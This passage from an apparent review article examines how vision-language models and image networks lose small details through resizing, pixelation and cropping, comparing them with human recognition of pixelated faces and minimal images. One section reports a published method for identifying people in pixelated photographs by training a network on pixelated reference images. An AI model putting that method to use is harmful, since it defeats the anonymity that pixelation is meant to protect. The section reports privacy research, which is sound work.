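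Huang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the answers it gave for full-size pictures over those it gave for shrunken ones. Training on one collection of tables raised accuracy on another, shown at 10% size, from 40.0% to 51.0%. The shrunken pictures contained no extra detail, so the model can't have been using everything in them before this training. Ordinary training on correct answers achieved about half of this gain, which suggests that some of it came from practice with tables rather than from better use of blurred text.

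### What commercial services do to a large photograph

Users of online VLM services often don't choose the size at which a picture reaches the model, because the service applies its own limits. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, worked out these limits for models then on sale and checked their account against the number of visual tokens each service reported.

Their example is a drone photograph of a car park, 8000 by 6000 pixels, in which one car is 20 pixels wide. Claude's service shrinks any picture until its longer side is at most 2576 pixels and it fits into 4,784 patches of 28 by 28 pixels:

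1. At a width of 2576 pixels, the photograph would need 92 × 69 = 6,348 patches, which is too many.
2. At 80 patches across and 60 down it would need 4,800, still slightly too many.
3. At 79 across and 60 down it needs 4,740, which fits. The photograph is now 79 × 28 = 2212 pixels wide.
4. The car shrinks in proportion, to 20 × 2212/8000, or about 5.5 pixels.

If the car is 40 pixels long and covers 800 pixels, resizing reduces it to about 61 pixels, less than a tenth of a single patch. This may be enough to tell a red car from a white one, but not to identify the car's make.

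The next table applies the other services' rules to the same photograph. The Gemini figures are estimates because Google doesn't publish how many pixels a token covers.

| Service | Rule | Width on arrival (pixels) | Width of the car (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | At most 4,784 patches of 28 × 28 | 2212 | 5.5 |
| Gemini, default | At most 1,120 tokens | about 2500 | about 6 |
| OpenAI, default | Full size, but no picture above 30,000 patches of 32 × 32 | rejected | – |
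| OpenAI, "high" | At most 2,500 patches of 32 × 32 | 1824 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B's host | At most 16,384 patches of 32 × 32 | about 4700 | about 12 |

OpenAI's default setting returns an error because the photograph needs 47,000 patches, so the user at least learns that something went wrong. A service that shrinks the picture returns an ordinary answer, which may give no sign that the car was only a few pixels wide after shrinking.

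### The eye exam

Vohra and Xu designed a test, similar to an optician's letter chart, to measure how many pixels a model needs, which the sizes in the table don't show. Each picture shows a random five-character code in black on a small white label, on a plain grey background that they call the canvas. A thick red ring around the label makes the code easy to find, so the only difficulty is reading it. The codes use 22 letters and digits, without lookalikes such as O and 0, so a random guess is right about once in five million attempts.

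The capital letters come in ten heights, from 4 to 128 pixels, on canvases of four sizes. With 20 codes for each combination, a model reads 800 pictures at each setting. Vohra and Xu fit a curve to the share of codes the model reads correctly and use it to find the height at which the model gets half of them right. They call this height the readable size and measure it in pixels of the original picture.

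| Model and setting | 1024-pixel canvas | 2048 | 4096 | 8000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, older and lower limit | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default size | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, lowest setting | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
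| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read letters 4.2 pixels tall on the smallest canvas but needed 12.0 pixels on the largest. Resizing explains most of this difference for the Claude models. The service shrinks the largest canvas to 2212 pixels, which reduces Sonnet's 12.0-pixel letters to 3.3 pixels, somewhat less than its 4.2. Haiku needed 14.4-pixel letters on the largest canvas, which shrink to 4.0 pixels, close to the 4.7 it needed on a canvas that wasn't resized. The remaining gaps are hard to interpret because many models went from reading almost nothing to reading almost everything between two neighbouring letter heights, so the exact readable size is uncertain.

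Comparing Claude's two limits is a more direct test. On the largest canvas, the current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older one, so letters should need to be 1.74 times as tall under the older limit. The measured ratios were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the 4096-pixel canvas, both ratios were lower, at about 1.55.

Qwen3.8-27B found the same letters harder to read when more empty grey surrounded them. Its host passes on the three smaller canvases at full size, so shrinking can't explain why the readable letter size grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across them. GPT-6.1 Sol also received those three canvases at full size and showed no such increase, so this weakness isn't common to all VLMs.

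Vohra and Xu predict from these results that, in a photograph of 7680 by 4320 pixels, Sonnet would need letters about 11 pixels tall, Haiku and the two Gemini models about 13, and OpenAI's models at the "high" setting 14 to 16. The letters on the grey canvas are sharp, high in contrast and marked with a ring, so text in a real scene would probably have to be larger.

### What cropping and tiling recover

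The original file still contains the detail that the service discards, so a user can send parts of it separately. Vohra and Xu tried this on 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs, with an extra option for "not enough detail to tell" that always counted as wrong. They compared three main ways of sending a photograph:

- **Whole:** the original file at the service's default setting.
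- **Tiles:** an overview of the photograph, plus four or nine overlapping pieces cut from the original.
- **Two-step zoom:** the model first names the region it needs, then receives that region at full detail together with the overview.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the tiles column, photographs at least 4000 pixels long were split into nine pieces and smaller ones into four.

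| Model | Whole | Tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

Tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 33 points, mostly because OpenAI's default setting had rejected 215 of the whole photographs. Sol was already right on 79.0% of the whole photographs that were accepted. The two-step zoom did about as well as tiles but used roughly 40% as many image tokens. Its success shows that the models could usually locate the right part of the photograph even when they couldn't make out the detail.

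Tiles helped even when the service had not shrunk the photograph, so undoing the shrinking can't be the only reason they work. Of the 601 photographs, 304 were small enough to reach Claude at full size, and on these tiles added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the 297 that the service shrank, tiles added 16.8 points for Haiku and 17.2 for Sonnet. About two fifths of Haiku's total gain and a quarter of Sonnet's therefore came from the full-size photographs.

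For those photographs, the model received the detail but failed to use it. Vohra and Xu suggest that cropping helps because the object fills more of the picture. Sonnet gained about 12 points more from cropping on shrunken photographs than on the others. This difference is only a rough estimate of how much shrinking hurts performance, because the larger photographs also came from different sets of questions.

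Vohra and Xu tested a program that decided whether to cut a photograph into tiles based on size alone. It used the eye exam to predict whether a detail 16 pixels tall would remain readable, and tiled the photograph only if it wouldn't. For Claude and Gemini, the program left at least 96% of the photographs whole and scored 11 to 14 points lower than tiling every photograph. In the one collection that marks the objects the questions are about, the typical object measured 36 pixels across its shorter side, more than twice the size the program used, yet tiling still raised scores by 8 to 18 points. Answering a question about an object in a crowded scene evidently takes more pixels than reading a sharp printed letter.

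### Whether models admit that a detail is unreadable

A missed detail does less harm if the model reports that it can't make it out. In the eye exam, the models mostly did this. When the letters were less than half the readable size, no model read a single code correctly, and none regularly claimed to have read one. In 98% of these cases, Sonnet and Sol stated high confidence that the code was unreadable.

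Vohra and Xu examined the wrong answers to questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but incorrectly with the whole photograph. Each reply included a confidence score from 0 to 100, and they counted scores of 70 or more as confident.

| Model | "Not enough detail to tell" (%) | Confident wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52 | 48 |
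| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57 | 43 |

Claude and Gemini chose "not enough detail" about equally often. In the other cases, Claude usually guessed with low confidence, while Gemini always guessed with high confidence. With printed codes, however, Gemini reported a reading or high confidence at most 14% of the time. Vohra and Xu attribute Gemini's change to the format, since a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess and a random code doesn't.

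These percentages cover missed details in general, not only those lost to shrinking, because tiles also helped with photographs that had not been shrunk. Some questions were selected by chance, since between 8 and 37 answers per model changed the other way, from right to wrong, when the model received tiles. The results also depend on the cutoff of 70, because a confidence of 65 from one company's model may mean the same as 80 from another's. The figures therefore don't prove that Claude is better at recognising its own errors, but they do show that Claude's stated confidence, unlike Gemini's, was a useful warning under these conditions.

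Claude's unsure replies were a good enough signal for deciding when to use tiles. Vohra and Xu sent the whole photograph first and used tiles only after an unsure reply. With this method, Haiku scored 72.4% and Sonnet 82.9%, within 1.4 points of tiling everything, and used 62 to 70% as many image tokens. All the models ran at a low reasoning level and gave one answer per question, so other settings could change both the confidence and the accuracy.

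### Details that arrive but go unused

Schild and de Melo tried to separate three stages at which a VLM can lose a detail: the picture is shrunk before the model receives it, the vision encoder makes errors when it cuts the picture into patches, or the language model spreads its attention too thinly. Only shrinking necessarily destroys information, since the detail may still be present in some form at the later stages.

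A toy calculation shows how attention could become a problem. Suppose one visual token contains the answer and gets an attention score of 5, while every other token gets 0. The usual formula turns a score s into a weight proportional to eˢ, so with N other tokens the important one receives a share of

e⁵ / (e⁵ + N)

Since e⁵ is about 148, the important token's share is 37% among 256 other tokens but 3.5% among 4,096. A trained model can counteract this dilution by giving that token a higher score.

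To test such effects without changing the detail itself, Schild and de Melo placed pictures on larger white backgrounds and gave ten models 1,000 questions from five collections. Adding white in both directions lowered accuracy by at most 10 points. Adding it in only one direction, which makes the picture very wide or very tall, lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 points, although it created fewer tokens. Pixtral still correctly answered an average of 71% of the questions it had originally got right when white was added in both directions, and 52% when it was added in one.

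If the number of tokens were the main problem, the larger backgrounds should have done more harm than they did. Schild and de Melo therefore blame the unusual proportions, which require position markers that rarely appeared in the model's training. They list attention dilution among their three main failure modes, but their results support it less strongly than that suggests.

The same experiment is relevant to the patch hypothesis from *VLM-RobustBench*. Models generally did slightly better with the picture in the centre than in the top left corner. In models that don't resize their input, a picture in the corner keeps its original division into patches, while a picture in the centre may not, so these models should do better with the picture in the corner if shifting the patch boundaries is harmful. Shifting them therefore doesn't seem to do much harm by itself, but the experiment doesn't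 show whether distorted content inside the patches does.

Schild and de Melo also took large photographs and painted everything white except the region needed to answer the question. All the models they tested did better on the painted versions. The relevant pixels were the same in both versions, so the surroundings must have caused some of the models' failures on the originals. This is consistent with the effect of tiles on photographs that reached Claude whole.

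Their broader conclusion, that only a small fraction of wrong answers come from basic limits in reasoning, goes further than the evidence. They base it on wrong answers that became right after the picture changed. Llama 3.2, for example, answered about half the questions wrongly at first, but only 11.4% of all questions wrongly under every condition. Guessing can produce the same pattern, since a model that guesses at random among four options each time has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

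Some of the changes also look random. LLaVA-1.5 reduces every picture to a fixed size, so enlarging a picture first should make almost no difference. Yet when the pictures were enlarged, it correctly answered only 75% of the questions it had originally got right. The scores are not adjusted for this kind of instability.

Measurements inside the model provide stronger evidence that a detail can survive and still go unused. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes, which are very simple classifiers that use a network's internal vectors as input. If a probe can name a dog's breed from the vision encoder's output, that output must contain information about the breed. They then compared the probes with the model's own answers. For LLaVA-NEXT, an open model from 2024, the results were:

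| Where the answer comes from | Dog breeds correct (%) | Counting objects correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 90.4 | 94.4 |
| Probe on the projector | 87.2 | 95.7 |
| The model's text answer | 31.0 | 81.2 |

The details that distinguish the breeds were still present after both the encoder and the projector, but fewer than a third of the written answers were correct. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to training, because dog breeds were the subject of only 0.17% of the examples used to fit the language model to the visual vectors. A version with a much larger language model reached 49.4%, still far below the accuracy of the probe on its encoder.

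The comparison favours the probes, because each was trained on labelled examples of the task it was tested on. A gap between the probes and the written answers therefore doesn't mean that the language model could easily have used the information. The models are also old, and the dogs were not tiny objects in huge photographs. On questions about the relative positions of objects, the probes did poorly and the written answers were better, so the encoder isn't always the stronger part.

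## How little detail people and networks need

Psychologists measured how much detail people need long before the eye exam for VLMs. People can recognise a familiar face from about a hundred grey squares and an object from a tiny piece of a photograph. Networks can also recognise images from very little detail, but they often use different parts of the picture than people do.

### Faces made of squares

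*The Recognition of Faces* (Harmon, 1973) describes experiments with pixelated portraits, which Harmon called block portraits. A computer reduced each photograph to 16 by 16 squares in 8 or 16 shades of grey. The face covered 108 of the 256 squares on average.

Twenty-eight people tried to match 14 portraits to a list of 28 names. They got 48% right, compared with less than 4% for guessing, but the scores for individual portraits ranged from 10 to 96%. Harmon suspected that the scores varied because of where the grid fell on each face. A dark eye of brightness 0.2 that fills one square stands out against skin of brightness 0.8, but if the eye falls half in one square and half in the next, both squares become 0.5 and the eye turns into a wide grey smear. Harmon moved the grid by half a square in different directions and found the best position for each portrait. With those positions, people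 got 95% right.

Up close, a block portrait looks like a pattern of squares. The face becomes easier to recognise when the viewer steps back, squints or shakes the picture, although all of these blur it further. Blurring helps because it removes false detail. In the earlier example of a wall that brightens by 0.1 per pixel, pixelation produced two flat blocks of 0.25 and 0.65 with a sharp edge between them. Averaging over a sliding window four pixels wide turns that edge into 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, which is the original slope. Blurring can't restore fine detail, but it makes the coarse pattern visible again.

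The sharp edges seem the obvious culprit, but Harmon and his colleague Bela Julesz found that they do little of the harm. Any picture is a sum of light-dark waves, some broad and some fine. In a block portrait of Abraham Lincoln, the real image consisted of waves that repeat up to 10 times over the height of the picture, and all the finer waves came from the squares. The researchers removed different ranges of these finer waves:

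- Removing everything above 10 repetitions made the face much easier to recognise.
- Removing only what was above 40 softened the edges of the squares but helped only slightly.
- Removing only the range from 10 to 40 made the face easier to recognise, although the finest waves remained.

The false waves between 10 and 40 are also the strongest, so they might hide the face through strength alone. To check this, the researchers added random noise of uniform strength to smoothly blurred portraits, which have no squares. Noise just finer than the picture's own waves hid the face more than noise at least four times as fine. They concluded that a false pattern hides the real one most when the two are close in scale, an effect called critical-band masking. Masking of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because adding more fine noise to a block picture can also make the hidden face easier to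 recognise. The noise may break up the squares, so that viewers stop seeing a grid.

False patterns may harm VLMs too, since Saxena and colleagues found severe pixelation more damaging than severe downsampling.

Harmon and his colleagues also tested smooth blur by itself. They replaced each point of a 256 by 256 portrait with the average of the area around it. People named 84% of the faces correctly when the area was 27 points wide, and almost 60% when it was 51 points wide. The stronger blur removed the eyes and mouth and left little more than the shape of the head, the hairline and the shoulders. One man with a round, bald head remained easy to recognise. The viewers only had to choose from a list of 28 people they knew, and such rough cues would be much less useful for picking a person out of thousands.

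### The smallest recognisable piece of a picture

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest pieces of a photograph in which people can still recognise the object. The search works as follows:

1. Show people a picture of the whole object and ask what it is.
2. If at least half answer correctly, make slightly smaller crops and a version with lower resolution, and test those.
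3. Continue with any version that at least half of the viewers recognise.
4. Stop at a picture that passes while all its reduced versions fail. This is a minimal image.

Some minimal images are only about 10 by 10 pixels. Recognition drops sharply, not gradually, when a minimal image is reduced any further. If 90% of people recognise the minimal image and 20% recognise a reduced version, the recognition gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that the gap averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer models that Ullman and colleagues tested on the same pictures. The human figure is based on the reduced version that people recognised least, so it is larger than it would be with a typical reduced version.

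The models of the time also recognised the minimal images poorly, even after training on such images. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the models lacked.

*Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017) reports follow-up experiments in which people described what they saw inside a minimal image and consistently identified several parts. In a crop of an eagle's head, for example, a viewer might point out the eye, the beak and the line of the neck. The paper concludes that the smallest recognisable images are also the smallest ones whose parts people can interpret.

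This result is relevant to the difference between recognition and understanding. A beak a few pixels wide would be unidentifiable by itself, so a viewer who identifies it must use its position relative to the eye and the outline of the head. Such a viewer can explain what each area of the picture shows, and could reject a lookalike whose parts are in the wrong places. A network might produce the label "eagle" from a patch of feathers or sky, without any of this understanding.

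It is unclear whether people identify the parts first and then the eagle, or recognise the eagle first and then work out where its beak must be. The 2017 paper compares minimal images with their unrecognisable reduced versions to find which part or relation is missing. The comparison supports the idea that parts help recognition, though every reduction also removes other pixels. The Weizmann Institute's *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision* describes a combination of the two, in which a rough first match triggers a second process that fills in the details and checks the match.

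People take far longer to recognise minimal images than whole objects, as expected if the process has several steps. In *What takes the brain so long* (2020), 50 milliseconds was enough for whole objects, while accuracy on minimal images could keep improving for seconds. The paper suggests that the extra time goes into identifying the parts. A whole object has many redundant clues, so a quick first impression is usually enough.

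An ordinary classifier has no output for parts, so their absence from its output isn't evidence that it failed to detect them. VLMs can answer questions about parts, which would allow a more direct comparison with people.

### Minimal images for networks

Ullman and colleagues tested the models on pieces that people had selected. A fairer test would also search for the pieces that are minimal for a network. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with three convolutional networks and 500 ImageNet photographs. They cut out every square region of a given size, resized it to the network's input size, and recorded whether the correct label was among the network's top five. Then they looked for regions where the result reversed when they either shifted the region by one pixel, which replaces one row or column, or reduced its width and height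 by two pixels.

The paper calls such regions fragile recognition images. For ResNet, almost 8% of the regions a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side were fragile when shrunk, compared with almost 2% of the regions four fifths as wide. The paper also calls the first rate eight times the second, so one of these figures must be wrong. In a photograph 300 pixels high, the larger regions are 240 pixels wide, so a cut to 238 pixels was sometimes enough to change the result. People's minimal images, by contrast, occur only when little of the object is visible.

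These rates count any region where at least one way of shrinking it reverses the result, and about half of the reversals go from wrong to right. The condition for people's minimal images is stricter, because people must fail to recognize every reduced version. About one in 250 of the smaller regions met the equivalent condition for ResNet.

Some fragile regions are unavoidable, because a network that labels some regions correctly and others incorrectly must have neighbouring regions where the result changes. The size of the change in the network's confidence between neighbours is more informative. In 40 pairs of regions that the researchers also showed to people, confidence in the correct label changed by an average of 56 percentage points.

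People's success rates on the two pictures in a pair differed by an average of 14.5 percentage points. Even that may overstate the effect of the change. A different group of 20 people saw each picture, so if the average ignores the direction of each difference, much of it is due to chance. With a success rate of 80%, two groups of 20 would differ by about ten points on average even if they saw the same picture. People also had an easier task than the networks, because they chose among only ten broad categories, such as dog or boat.

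On six of Ullman and colleagues' original pictures, Srivastava and colleagues found an average of 13.4 minimal images for the network and 5.3 for people. This comparison favours people, because the researchers tested the network on every region but tested people on only a small share of them. The locations of the minimal images are better evidence of a difference. They overlapped by less than 6%, and people's minimal images centred on meaningful parts such as the eagle's head and wing, while many of the network's contained mostly background.

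The networks' known sensitivity to an object's position doesn't fully explain these failures. In a further experiment, a small network labelled 12-pixel pictures placed on a black background. The network used pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in an area and so discards its exact position. With small pooling areas, moving the picture by one pixel changed the label 75% of the time. Pooling over the whole picture cut this to 10%. But when the researchers moved the frame of the crop instead, about 65% of 12-pixel regions remained fragile even with the largest pooling area. Moving the frame adds pixels on one side and removes them on the other, so it slightly changes the content. Adding crops to the training pictures reduced the number of fragile regions but left many.

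Funke and colleagues came closer to repeating the original search with a network. They used BagNet-33, a classifier that bases its decision on patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and cropped each picture or reduced its resolution until the network's confidence in the correct label fell below 0.5. On Ullman and colleagues' pictures, the average gap in confidence between a minimal image and its best reduced version was 0.99. Using the best reduced version should make the gap smaller. For a picture of glasses, confidence fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

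The value of 0.99 doesn't mean that the network was more sensitive than people, because it describes one network's confidence, while the human figure is the share of people who answered correctly, and differences between people smooth out the drop. But the result undermines the claim that only human vision shows a sharp drop. Funke and colleagues conclude that people and networks differ only in which features are minimal for them. They add that if networks' failure on people's minimal images proved that networks lack something critical for recognition, people's poor results on a network's minimal images would prove the same about people.

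### Results with newer models

Newer networks are still sensitive to tiny changes. *Lost in Translation* (2024) gives examples in which moving a picture by one pixel made the vision encoders DINOv2 and OpenCLIP match it to a different training picture. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), researchers searched for the small shifts of the crop frame that reduced accuracy most. An ordinary vision transformer lost more accuracy than the other standard transformers, while one designed to prevent aliasing did best. Better design can therefore reduce the problem, and aliasing probably causes some of it.

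Some VLMs now recognise incomplete pictures better than people do. Tousi, Shayanfar and Mur (2025) covered parts of photographs and asked people and networks to categorise them. VLMs beat people on the most heavily covered pictures, and their mistakes resembled people's. Most networks trained only on images lost accuracy steeply and were biased towards certain categories whatever the picture showed. But people had to respond quickly, and they take longer than usual to recognise minimal images, so with more time they might have matched the VLMs.

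*Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026) extends the search for minimal images to 36 short first-person videos of actions such as closing something. It first crops the videos in steps to find the smallest recognisable pieces, then tests how much recognition depends on temporal information. Temporal information matters because a hand next to a drawer can look the same in a single frame whether the drawer is opening or closing.

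### Identifying pixelated faces

Newspapers and broadcasters pixelate faces to hide people's identities, assuming that a face viewers can't recognise is safe. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) tested whether networks could still identify such faces. They assumed an attacker who had ordinary photographs of everyone who might be in the picture and knew the size of the blocks. The attacker pixelates these photographs in the same way and trains a network to name the person directly from the blocks, without reconstructing the original face.

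The researchers trained a separate convolutional network for each image collection and block size, and tested it on pictures not used in training. FaceScrub contains photographs of 530 celebrities from online articles, and AT&T contains ten portraits each of 40 people. They also used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of vehicles and animals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

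| Collection | Guessing | Original pictures | 4 × 4 blocks | 8 × 8 blocks | 16 × 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, 530 people | 0.19 | 75.49 | 69.91 | 65.25 | 57.56 |
| AT&T, 40 people | 2.5 | 95.00 | 96.25 | 95.00 | 96.25 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.71 | 96.17 | 83.42 | 52.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 89.57 | 70.21 | 53.95 | 31.81 |

The largest blocks reduced a FaceScrub picture to 14 by 14 values and an AT&T picture to about 6 by 7. The network still identified 77 of the 80 AT&T test pictures, one more than it did with the originals.

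McPherson and colleagues tested no human viewers, so this result doesn't show that networks can identify faces that people can't. They only hypothesised that people would find the most heavily pixelated AT&T faces hard to identify. With YouTube's face blurring, they reported that they couldn't identify the faces themselves, while the network identified 57.75% of the AT&T faces. Harmon's viewers did well with about 108 squares per face, but they knew the people and chose from 28 names. A fair comparison would give people and networks the same faces, the same list of names and the same practice. Practice matters because networks can beat people on distortions the networks have trained on, as Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018.

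Pixelation leaves more than enough information to tell a few hundred people apart. Even with eight shades of grey, 42 blocks can form about 10³⁸ different patterns. Recognition is difficult because two photographs of one person never produce exactly the same pattern. The network learned which differences to ignore from eight training pictures per person in AT&T and about 115 in FaceScrub.

The attack can name only people who are in the training pictures, and a network trained on one block size may fail on another. The test pictures also came from the same collections as the training pictures, so similar backgrounds or near-copies of a photograph may have helped the networks. But the networks were simple even for 2016, and the researchers expected better ones to identify more faces.

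Video can reveal more than a single picture. When a face moves behind a fixed grid, each frame averages slightly different areas of the face, as with Harmon's shifted grids. McPherson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recognised famous faces more often in obscured film clips than in obscured still pictures, and a method that combines the changing blocks of a video into a clearer picture.

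The results for digits show most clearly that a network can use the remaining detail without recognising shapes as people do. Pixelation with 16 by 16 blocks reduces a digit to four grey squares, yet the network still named 52% of the digits correctly. The squares show only how much ink was in each quarter of the picture, not its strokes. The network must have learned which amounts are typical of each digit, and someone with a table of those amounts could make the same guesses without ever seeing a digit.

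## What the cases share and how the failures are explained

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for failures like these: too few suitable training images, learned shortcuts, no knowledge of how scenes produce images, and unfair comparisons with people. The table compares the seven cases these explanations would have to cover.

| Case | What changes in the image | Is the needed information still there? | Does training on the change help? | How do people do? |
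|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows on traffic signs | Part of the sign gets darker | Yes, the digits keep their contrast | Partly; even with edge maps, the attack works on about one German sign in five | Untested, but the signs should be easy to read |
| Unexpected braking in Teslas | Unknown, though many complaints mention shadows | Unknown | Unknown | Drivers reported nothing in the lane ahead |
| Direction of a missing or wrong shadow | The shadow disappears or points the wrong way | Yes, in the rest of the scene | Untested | 86 to 93% correct, but much worse on subtle errors |
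| Mirrors, glass and water | A copy of an object appears where no object is | Usually, in the frame and the surroundings | Partly; detectors learn to label reflections but make many errors | 85% correct on MIRA-Bench without depth maps |
| Pixelated photographs | Averaging removes detail and adds block edges | Partly | Probably for similar blocks, not for other distortions | Untested on ImageNet-C |
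| Small details in resized images | Fewer pixels reach the model | Often only in the original file | Somewhat; sending separate crops also helps | Untested |
| Tiny crops and pixelated faces | Almost all detail disappears | Enough for a name or a category | Yes for faces of known people, only partly for crops | They recognise some crops of about 10 by 10 pixels |

The three disturbances differ in whether a program could undo them. A shadow changes brightness but leaves shapes in place. If a program knew where the shadow lay and that the shadow let through 40% of the light, it could divide a shaded pixel's value of 0.32 by 0.4 to recover the original 0.8. Pixelation can't be reversed like this, because thousands of patterns average to the same grey block. In a mirror reflection, every pixel correctly records the light that reached the camera, so there is nothing to undo. The program's mistake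 is to place the reflected object behind the glass.

The disturbances differ so much that one explanation is unlikely to fit all seven cases, especially since most of the evidence for the four explanations comes from images altered in other ways.

### Too few suitable training images

If networks fail on unusual pictures because they have seen too few of them, larger training sets should help. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, provide the best evidence that they help. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes, and noisy or blurred photographs, and tested 52 models trained on between one million and about one billion images.

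Larger training datasets improved accuracy more than any change in model design. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 940 million images were more accurate than a small vision transformer trained on one million. The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 test sets.

The researchers also checked whether models and people were wrong about the same pictures. Two viewers who are each right 95% of the time will agree by luck on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pictures, counting those that both get right and those that both get wrong. The researchers corrected for this with a measure called error consistency:

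error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck)

If the two viewers agree on 95% of the pictures, the result is 0.045/0.095, or 0.47. Two viewers with unrelated errors would score 0. On the 12 sets where models beat people, the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors, so matching people's accuracy didn't mean recognising pictures in the same way.

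People still did better than the models on the other five sets, but models trained on more images came closer to human accuracy and made errors more like those people made. One of the five sets used blurred images, which were the closest of the 17 sets to pixelation. None of the 17 contained pixelation, added shadows or added reflections. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, so they might have done better with more time.

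Adding a few well-chosen images to the training data can also help. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) describes a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 categories, plus 100 computer-rendered images with lighting chosen to fool it. The researchers then photographed real oranges under projected patterns of light. They report that training on rendered images can improve accuracy on real photographs, though oranges are a very narrow test.

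Most large VLMs did little better than chance on ShadowBench at inferring where a missing shadow would fall. They may have lacked training questions about shadows, just as LLaVA-NEXT had few training examples about dog breeds. A shortage of pictures can't easily explain the results, because outdoor photographs taken in sunshine nearly always contain shadows, and the models must have trained on enormous numbers of them.

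### Failures inside the training range

If the data explanation is right, a network trained on a full range of conditions should also make few errors within that range. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, tested this with about half a million computer-rendered images of objects in 11 categories. They chose the camera position, viewing direction, lens and lighting at random from fixed ranges, which were the same for training and test images. All objects had the same plain material and background, so the network could not use either as a shortcut.

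They then took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for a small change in camera or lighting that caused an error. The search stayed within the training range and added no noise to the picture. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Network | Accuracy on random test images | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75 | 71 | 42 |
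| Network designed to prevent aliasing | 82 | 45 | 40 |
| Network designed to ignore sideways shifts | 80 | 53 | 25 |
| Vision transformer | 58 | 85 | 65 |

ResNet-18's failures involved an average camera change of 1.8% of the available range and an average lighting change of 6.5%. The failures did not cluster at odd angles or in particular lighting, whereas human errors tend to. So networks can fail under conditions that were included in their training.

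But an image can be inside the range and still be far from every training image. A scene with one light takes 21 numbers to describe, ten for the camera and eleven for the light. Dividing each number's range in half gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations, more than four times the number of training images. Most combinations therefore had no example, and scenes with more lights, up to four, have far more combinations.

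In a simpler experiment, Madan and colleagues trained small networks to separate two kinds of list, one with every number between −10 and 10 and the other with every number between 20 and 40. Checking whether the first number is above 15 would always give the right answer. The networks scored above 99% on random test lists, yet for almost every list they classified correctly, the search found a nearby allowed list that they misclassified.

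A random list of 100 numbers of the first kind almost always has an average between −2 and 2. Suppose a network learns to call a list the second kind when its average is above 8. It would classify practically every random list correctly, but it would misclassify a list of the first kind made up entirely of nines, which is allowed. Even millions of random examples would almost never include such a list, so training wouldn't correct the error.

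Some of the networks became robust with enough data. But lists of 100 numbers required almost a hundred times as much data as lists of 20, and for lists of 500, even 10 million examples weren't enough. Adding 20,000 of the failures to a training set of 100,000 lists of 100 numbers didn't help.

The random starting weights mattered as well as the data. In one robust network trained on 20-number lists, repeated searches found nearby errors for only 14% of the correct lists. Retraining on the same data from new random starting weights raised the rate to 99%.

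These results make the data explanation less optimistic without refuting it. More images help, but covering the range of conditions isn't enough, and the number of images needed may grow steeply as scenes vary in more ways. The search looks for the worst case, as the shadow attack on signs does, but the ordinary error rate was also high, at 18 to 42% in the table. Some of the views, such as upside-down objects in coloured light, might also be hard for people.

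### Texture and other shortcuts

A network can also learn an unreliable rule from plenty of suitable pictures. In a well-known example, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested networks on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50 chose the shape 22.1% of the time, AlexNet 42.9% and people 95.9%.

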